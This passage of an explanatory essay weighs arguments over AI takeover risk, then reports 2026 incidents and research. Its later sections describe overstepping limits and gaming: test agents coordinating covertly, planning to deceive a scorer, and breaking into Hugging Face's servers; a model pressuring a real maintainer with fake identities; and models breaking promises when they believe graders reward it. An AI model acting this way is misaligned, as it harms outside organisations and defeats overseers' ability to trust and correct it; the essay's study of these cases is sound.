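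Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason. They say that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want governments to restrict AI must therefore justify their estimates, while those who think the estimates are too low do not have to justify their view. Yet in the same essay, they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. He added that the uncertainty doesn't show that governments should restrict AI either.

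The duty to give reasons for a belief is different from the duty to justify an action. Anyone who makes a claim should give reasons for it, including someone who says that AI will be safe. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) sorts the ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI and argues that each faces its own challenges. Someone who expects technical progress to stall has to explain what will stop it, and someone who expects people to catch dangerous systems in time has to explain how those people will recognise them. Only someone who says "I don't know" doesn't have to give reasons, and that position supports neither confidence nor alarm.

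Societies assign the burden of proof for actions in different ways. A prosecutor has to prove guilt because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and someone who sees AI restrictions as a punishment for developers will likewise want the government to prove the danger. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, because patients bear the risk. Someone who sees superintelligence as an untested drug for the whole world will want its developers to meet the same standard. Véliz observes that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones who decide, which favours the drug comparison for systems that could harm people who never agreed to use them.

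### Acting on a risk nobody can measure

Since people insure their houses without expecting a fire, a risk doesn't have to be probable to justify a precaution. How probable it has to be depends on the size of the loss, the cost of the precaution and how much it helps:

expected benefit = probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × size of the loss

Suppose a takeover would kill all 8.3 billion people alive and a government would spend $1 million to save a life, so the loss would be valued at $8,300 trillion. Suppose also that a testing programme would cost $10 billion and remove 1% of the risk, while a long pause in AI development would cost $20 trillion and remove half the risk. All the figures except the population are invented for illustration.

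| Chance of takeover | Benefit of testing (cost: $10 billion) | Benefit of pause (cost: $20 trillion) | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $16.6 trillion | $830 trillion | Both |
| 2% | $1.66 trillion | $83 trillion | Both |
| 0.2% | $166 billion | $8.3 trillion | Testing only |
| 0.01% | $8.3 billion | $415 billion | Neither |

The reader whose estimate went from 2% to 20% and back would support both precautions throughout. The critic who rebutted the argument greatly lowered the reader's estimate without changing her decision. To change it, the critic would have to show that the probability of takeover is far below 2%, that the precautions cost more than the reader thinks, or that they don't work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, the benefit of the pause is negative in every row, and a higher p(doom) makes the pause look worse.

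One objection is that such reasoning could justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger says he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but multiplying even a tiny probability by enough deaths implies that you should pay. If you still refuse, he can raise the number. Narayanan and Kapoor see an older version of the problem, Pascal's wager, in the reasoning of people who count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent ten quadrillion future lives, a one in a billion chance of it is an expected loss of ten million lives, which would justify almost any sacrifice to reduce the risk.

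The table partly avoids this by counting only people alive today, and at 0.01% doing nothing comes out best. The mugger also relies on probabilities much smaller than 2%. The objection is much stronger against someone whose only reason for the 2% is that nobody can rule takeover out. Nobody can rule out the mugger's magic either, or the possibility that a pause in AI research would prevent a discovery that would save humanity from something else. Such possibilities support conflicting actions, so a person who acts on one has to explain why it deserves more weight than the others. Proponents can do that only with arguments about how AI systems develop and behave, so the dispute again depends on the evidence.

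In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Englander agrees, but asks that the policies also do some good if the risk is high. Luuk's main proposal, to limit what AI agents can do without authorisation, might meet both conditions. In his digital simulation, requiring approval at a few critical points cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A company might want the same approvals to stop an ordinary agent from deleting its customer records.

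## The argument that takeover talk serves interests or distracts

Some critics answer takeover claims by asking who makes them and who profits when people believe them. In September 2026, Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, warned in the online publication Zeteo against assuming that the AI industry can be trusted to say where its technology is heading. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the technology's makers know best. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

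Some critics say that the AI industry uses talk of doom to advertise its products, obtain rules that keep out competitors, and draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

### Danger as advertising

OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at enormous valuations. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technology ever made, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilisation. He accepts that a warning can serve as advertising and still be true.

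The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* traces the use of doomsday warnings as marketing to 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. OpenAI later released the model, and little happened except that people became more curious about the company. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release and gave a few companies access. According to Huxiu, a Chinese business site, the announcement warning of the danger also listed a price of $125 per million output tokens (pieces of words).

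But AI companies choose other messages in their advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The ones he describes offer to organise a book club or help with a eulogy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI labs were "in full panic" over the public's dislike of AI and did not know how to show its benefits amid so many horror stories. If fear was meant to win over customers and voters, it worked badly. It might still impress investors, who can profit from a technology that the public dislikes.

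### What a motive can show

A motive is a good reason to discount testimony. When Coxon says that senior staff express fear in private, outsiders have to rely on his and his colleagues' word. Bayes' rule shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose a reader who puts the chance of takeover at 2% thinks that a disinterested insider would issue a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning multiplies her odds by 6 and raises her estimate to about 11%. Now suppose that warnings are profitable, so an insider would issue one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% if it were not. The multiplier falls to 2, and her estimate rises only to about 4%. If insiders would be equally likely to warn either way, her estimate stays at 2%, and their profit motive alone gives her no reason to lower it.

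A motive is also a reason to check a claim more carefully, and checking sometimes confirms it. The Straits Times column is sceptical of Anthropic's marketing but calls its evidence on Mythos unsettling, because the model found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Coxon's thread offered less to check. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that defends the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, fairly points out that Coxon produced no hidden memo or data, and that when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners he answered, "No, not yet." Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic hold these beliefs, but their agreement doesn't show that the beliefs are right.

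It is a fallacy to treat a speaker's motive as proof that a claim is false. The philosopher LaBossiere suspects that the warnings are partly a rhetorical move, but notes in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026) that an executive could tell a "true lie" by saying that AI will kill everyone, not believing it, and turning out to be right. Motive also has no bearing on an argument that others can examine for themselves. For example, whether Cotra is right that training rewards a model for misleading its graders does not depend on who pays her.

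The same limit applies to criticism of an idea's origins. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that some critics trace all concern about misaligned AI to these ideologies and, through them, to eugenics. That history could explain why certain people find the idea of superintelligence attractive or frightening, but it can't settle whether they are right. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, and the statistical tests they developed are still valid.

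### People with little to gain

The claim that takeover talk is advertising does not explain where the worry began, because the people who first raised and endorsed it had no chatbot to sell. Scott Alexander pointed out in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the worry came from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

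The argument also does not fit people who leave AI companies. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Robert O'Callahan left Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that if companies were using doom as marketing, they would not discourage their staff from discussing it, and worried employees would not have to keep resigning to talk about it.

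This is good evidence against a coordinated campaign by the whole industry, but weaker evidence against one by Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs after they endorsed Coxon's warning, and The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon too. People who resign may also still own shares, and they can gain attention, a book contract or a job at a campaign group. Still, a warning deserves more weight if the speaker gives up a salary to make it than if it raises the value of his employer.

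Richard Seymour makes a better version of the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He thinks they justify their work with the belief that if conscientious people don't build superintelligence, worse people will. Such a belief can benefit a company even if nobody is lying.

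Sincere people can also be an unrepresentative group. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is unlikely to spend a career trying to align it, so a safety team will contain many worried people whatever the true risk. They also read the same papers and talk to one another, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views independently. These are reasons to give less weight to the number of insiders who agree, without accusing them of bad faith.

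### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for companies to "pace the frontier", with outside monitors, government intervention and eventually an international agreement that would include China. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. The Dossier, which opposes AI regulation, accused them of wanting an "AI cartel". It argued that smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply, so the companies that had raced ahead without rules would keep others from catching up.

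Safety rules can favour large companies over small ones. A hypothetical $50 million safety audit would be a minor expense for a company with tens of billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up. Whether a particular rule has this effect depends on how legislators write it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which is itself critical of takeover talk, describes American measures aimed at models whose training uses more than a certain amount of computing power. A threshold like this spares small companies until they try to catch up with the leaders. A slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage, but it would also delay the products they need to pay for their data centres.

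Capture also explains some speakers much better than others. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that Anthropic supports state laws in New York and California, whereas OpenAI wants only federal regulation. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, argues against any slowdown. According to a Reuters passage in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, the biggest AI companies want either less regulation or to help write it. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, which would eliminate the market that a cartel would want to protect.

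Sacks's supporters reply that the campaigners and the companies share backers. Amuse on X notes that Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is associated with a fund that recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was among the first to share Coxon's thread. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The shared funding is a reason not to count Anthropic's staff and the AI Futures Project as wholly independent sources, but it is a poor explanation for more than 100 million views in a day. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* remarks that if a paid campaign could achieve that, the AI industry would have a much better image.

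### Paid doubt and paid alarm

Companies can also profit from doubt about AI risk. In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, warned that AI companies might copy a tactic from the tobacco industry. To delay regulation, tobacco companies from the 1950s spread the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. Baum thought the tactic could work even better for superintelligence because the uncertainty is harder to resolve and many of the relevant experts build the technology themselves.

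Baum considered most existing scepticism honest and said it might be correct. He found no advertising campaigns by sceptics in 2018, only hints of politics, such as academics who played down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. He also foresaw the opposite tactic, in which companies express concern in order to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their love of nature. (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* summarises his follow-up paper on how to prevent and correct false beliefs.)

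By 2026 both sides were running campaigns. The two largest networks were built around super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American federal elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the November midterms:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
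| Backers include | Anthropic, Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Bores lost his primary. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of the money also doesn't pay for arguments about takeover. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future's plan to run advertisements about subjects such as immigration, including some advertisements that would not mention AI.

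Other spending relates more directly to the dispute. The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a large sum to promote the message that AI will destroy humanity, with a script already written. She refused, and Huxiu says the firm would not name its client. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile account, cites reports by Fox News and NBC about Humans First, which calls itself a conservative movement. According to those reports, its first employees were staff of the Center for AI Safety, and the Center lent it start-up money.

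On the other side, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that companies or their allies had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to share pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose it. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future, to two accounts that posed as opponents. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "Jonathan Doomer", posted that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away. At least one takeover claim on X therefore seems to have come from people who wanted such claims to look ridiculous.

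Johnston, who runs an AI industry watchdog, concedes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that many well-funded groups promote the message about AI risk and deserve scepticism. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic might profit from them should discount Huang's and Andreessen's reassurances for the same reason. Since both sides might profit from what they say, their financial interests are little help in deciding who is right.

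### Whether takeover talk crowds out present harms

The distraction charge became prominent in 2023, when Gebru, Bender and others criticised the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Bristow and colleagues summarise the objection that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing, such as biased decisions about jobs and policing. Ball adds energy use, stolen intellectual property and the power of the technology companies themselves. He quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says that if governments write regulations around a "future fantasy", they will give up the hard work of governing existing technology.

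Part of this causal claim can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

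The headlines about existential risk slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third study, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

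In the experiments, a few headlines about extinction didn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. This is evidence against the claim that takeover talk makes the public complacent about present harms, though the experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. They also leave open the claim that takeover talk takes up space, money and time. A person can rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper has one front page, a foundation has one budget and a parliament has a limited number of sitting days.

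The evidence on whether takeover claims draw attention and resources away from AI ethics is patchy. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that they could leave less attention for bias if the attention available for AI's social consequences is fixed, but that both topics may gain if the claims bring new people to the whole subject. He cites a study by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose considerably during 2023, after the open letters on extinction. ChatGPT had also become famous by then, so the letters may not have been the cause. Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, calls the evidence inconclusive.

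AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. To show that this money was diverted from work on AI's present harms, critics would need evidence that the foundation would otherwise have funded that work rather than, for example, malaria nets.

The charge of distraction has most force when applied to lawmakers' time. Soares says that about six members of Congress came with urgent questions to a meeting he had planned with just one in September 2026. That time did not go to present harms such as biased hiring software. Yet present harms have stayed on the agenda. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes an observer who saw a "big wave" of state policy on immediate harms, such as chatbots that exploit children. In November, two months after Coxon's thread, 43 American cities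 voted to restrict the building of data centres, according to NDTV Profit, though nobody knows how many would have done so without the alarm about takeover.

More broadly, Häggström argues that the charge depends on whether the danger is real. Any time legislators spend on takeover is wasted if it is impossible, but if the chance is 2%, some time is well spent, and critics and proponents have to argue about how much.

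## What AI systems have done in 2025 and 2026

The behaviour of existing AI systems bears on two cruxes, or questions on which a change of mind would change one's conclusion. The first is whether AI systems develop and act on aims that nobody intended, as predicted in the third premise of the takeover argument. The second is whether they are becoming capable enough for this to matter. Their behaviour can't, however, show how probable a takeover is.

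Much of the earlier evidence about AI systems' aims came from scenarios researchers invented, so critics could reply that the model was playing a part in a story. In July 2026, agents in two tests attacked real organisations. The same month, a third group of researchers published measurements of how training changes whose wishes a model follows.

### The breach of Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking skill. In each test, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

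The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report. Cotra also wrote the argument about the imaginary company Magma, so she already had a view when she began investigating the incident.

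The trouble began when an agent spent seven hours on its task and concluded that nobody could do it in the intended way. It found that it could leave messages for other agents in the internal store of software packages they all used. Its first message was a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and by 13 July about 1,200 had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

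The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct flag. But they had read the paper that describes the tests, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a scorer that OpenAI was not using. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that could help only the others.

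The agents went to Hugging Face to look for details of the scorer in the datasets there. On 10 July an agent found passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible.

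The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, saying this would mean manipulating a real person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

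Proponents of the takeover argument can point out that this closely matches Cotra's prediction. Training rewards high scores, and the agents pursued a high score by means they knew their developer did not want. They also cooperated without being told to, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect of many copies of one system. OpenAI's review of its own training supports this reading. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and the training procedure rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and attempts to access systems outside the task both increased during the training runs behind the incident.

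Critics can point to poor security. Kaplan blamed incompetence and negligence, and the details partly support him. After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents misusing the package store but decided to let the tests continue. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. The tests were also faulty. They included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and the creators of ExploitGym think that many of these are impossible. These 198 make up only 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that its customers' products use, the tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

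However, Kaplan was wrong to deny that the agents had coordinated and broken out. OpenAI launched them separately, but they organised themselves and broke out by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

Another sceptical explanation is that the agents were imitating their training text, which contains many accounts of hackers and secret collectives. This might explain the excited tone of their messages ("OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board"), but it explains less well why the behaviour became more common during reinforcement learning, after the model had learned from that text.

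Bad security and bad aims can both be part of the explanation. The faulty tests explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why so few of them stopped and reported the problem. To find out which matters more, OpenAI could give the same model impossible tasks in a secure environment and tell it plainly that an honest report of failure will earn full marks. The agents should then report failure if the faulty tests were to blame. If they still look for forbidden routes, training has given them a more general habit. The hundredfold fall doesn't show which matters more, because a model that only maximizes its score would also behave better when its instructions suggest that someone is judging its conduct.

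Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to investigate. They caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that some of the analysis was dishonest. They did not examine how the behaviour seen in the attack arose in training, or whether the agents that took part would have done something worse in other circumstances.

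### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The second incident took place between 25 and 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but AISI deliberately connected the models to it and did not tell them to stay off (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

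In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. After several failures, it turned to a real open-source software project that it mistook for part of the test. It submitted malicious code and then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes from the model's reasoning. Early on, it ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and continued the attack.

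In October, AISI published an analysis of why this happened. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done, then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would be harmful. They repeatedly rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. It justified the attacks by concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

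This looks like an early form of the predicted problem, because the model could state the relevant moral rule but did not follow it when it interfered with the task. A faulty test may also explain the behaviour. According to Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The safeguards were off in this case too. Hacking exercises are also usually simulated, so a model has good reason to treat what it sees in one as simulated.

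A separate experiment by Anthropic suggests that the test alone does not explain the attack. Anthropic restarted the incident from one point in the transcript and let different models continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. All four models faced the same situation, so something about Mythos 5 made a large difference. The result is also evidence against the claim that present training methods must produce this behaviour, because the other three models mostly refrained. However, AISI saw other models attempt similar attacks in simulated tests.

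Researchers need to change what the model believes about its target to tell an honest mistake from motivated reasoning. If the model attacks only because it thinks the target is simulated, it should stop when it learns the target is real. AISI tried to test this with its rewritten summaries, and the result is evidence against an honest mistake. But a model may not believe what it is told in a test. AISI said in August that it didn't know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, and the October experiment can't entirely remove that doubt.

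### Whether models work for their graders

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way round this difficulty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs through further training instead of through a prompt. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader (here an automatic one) rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that cares about its users look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers needed cases where what the grader rewards conflicts with what users want.

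They began with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is a subtraction:

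grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, zero for one that ignores both the grader and the leadership, and −100 for one that always follows the leadership. Højmark and colleagues repeated the measurement for two other style features and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, the leadership, users and an invented European law.

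They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a training run meant only to improve capability, with no safety training. Across 14 kinds of programming task, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while its preferences among the other three authorities changed much less. If the model had simply become better at absorbing documents, it should have responded more strongly to all four.

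The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The figures show how often each copy broke its promise.

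| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was almost perfectly honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and broke its promise most of the time when it believed that it wouldn't be. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify official reports, gave a similar pattern. The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, but the experiment shows that a belief about the grader could stop the dishonesty. This is worrying because it suggests that good behaviour in a test may depend on what the model believes the test rewards.

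This is the closest anyone has come to testing Cotra's claim that capable models will learn to play the training game, and the trend is in the direction she expected. The method also passed some checks. When the researchers trained models to please a known authority, the method mostly identified the right authority. In a model that Redwood had separately trained to cheat on programming tests, the grader gap for one stylistic feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

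A sceptic can fairly point to several limits in these results. On two of the four main programming tests, the evidence for an increase was mixed. OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training might have removed the tendency. The researchers used an unusual method to instil the beliefs, which were false. Seeking a grader's approval also doesn't imply seeking power, and a model that seeks only high marks might be easy to satisfy.

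Whether such a model would be easy to satisfy depends on why it seeks approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Their measurement can't distinguish between the two. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a later post by the team, says that the strongest reason to expect trouble in correcting such models applies to the second kind. Researchers could look for it by changing a model's belief about whether anyone will grade or retrain it. If the model believed nobody would, the first kind would lose its reason to please, while the second should begin to act on its hidden aim. Good behavior whether or not the model expects grading or retraining would be evidence against both motives.

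Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to answer such questions, because a model can take its grader into account without writing that it is doing so. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which relies heavily on written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible for agents that wrote openly about what they were doing, but the monitoring may be less reliable for agents that don't.

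### The runs in which nothing happened

Incidents like these make the news, but a fair assessment has to count the uneventful runs too. In AISI's hacking test, 112 of the 122 runs involved no unauthorised action. In ExploitGym, only a small minority of the agents found the message board, but most of those that found it and were active during the attack joined in. The low overall rate may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity more than restraint.

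Anthropic searched its records after discovering that some of its models had reached real systems during tests. An outside company had built these tests and connected them to the internet by mistake, while telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic search had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. The rate is reassuringly low, but it includes only serious incidents that Claude could recognise, and most of those transcripts probably gave the model little reason to misbehave.

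In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research. A system that wanted to escape correction, as in the takeover argument, would have reason to do so. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. This is evidence against the models having hidden aims, though it is weaker if the models recognised that they were being tested.

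These findings support the premise that training doesn't reliably produce the aims developers intend, but they give much less support to the claim that models have stable aims of their own. The motives that Wijk and colleagues recorded were mostly to pass a test, obtain tools or help other agents. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, and it led to crimes against a real company, but it is very different from a plan to control anyone's future.

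### How fast capabilities are growing

A system with unintended aims is dangerous only if it is very capable. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

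If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, the time horizon would reach that level in mid-2030. The difference matters to a government planning a safety law, but both dates fall within the decade in which Hubinger and others place the danger.

The measure leaves out much that a takeover would require. A model that fails half the time is not reliable, software tasks with checkable answers are unusually well suited to AI, and nobody tries to stop the model while it works. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that AI agents can succeed against opposition, since they got past the defences of two technology companies. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out within days, which fits the sceptics' view that people can respond to harm short of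 catastrophe.

AI research may be the most important skill to watch, because recursive self-improvement depends on it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. Thorstad had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion lacked evidence that each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and METR's finding is evidence of that kind. Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic withheld most of the data METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

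By contrast, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which two models fell far short of human researchers. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without matching the human method, but they already had information about it.

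The two findings are compatible, because the work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI instantly did half of the research, such as the coding, progress would be twice as fast even if the models never had an original idea, but it would get no faster until they took over more of the human half. METR's result shows that AI already speeds up its own development, and Epoch's suggests that in October people still supplied some of the most important ideas. If, in repeated tests like Epoch's, models began to match human methods they had not seen, the main reason to expect a limit would be gone.

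### How large the risk was in 2026

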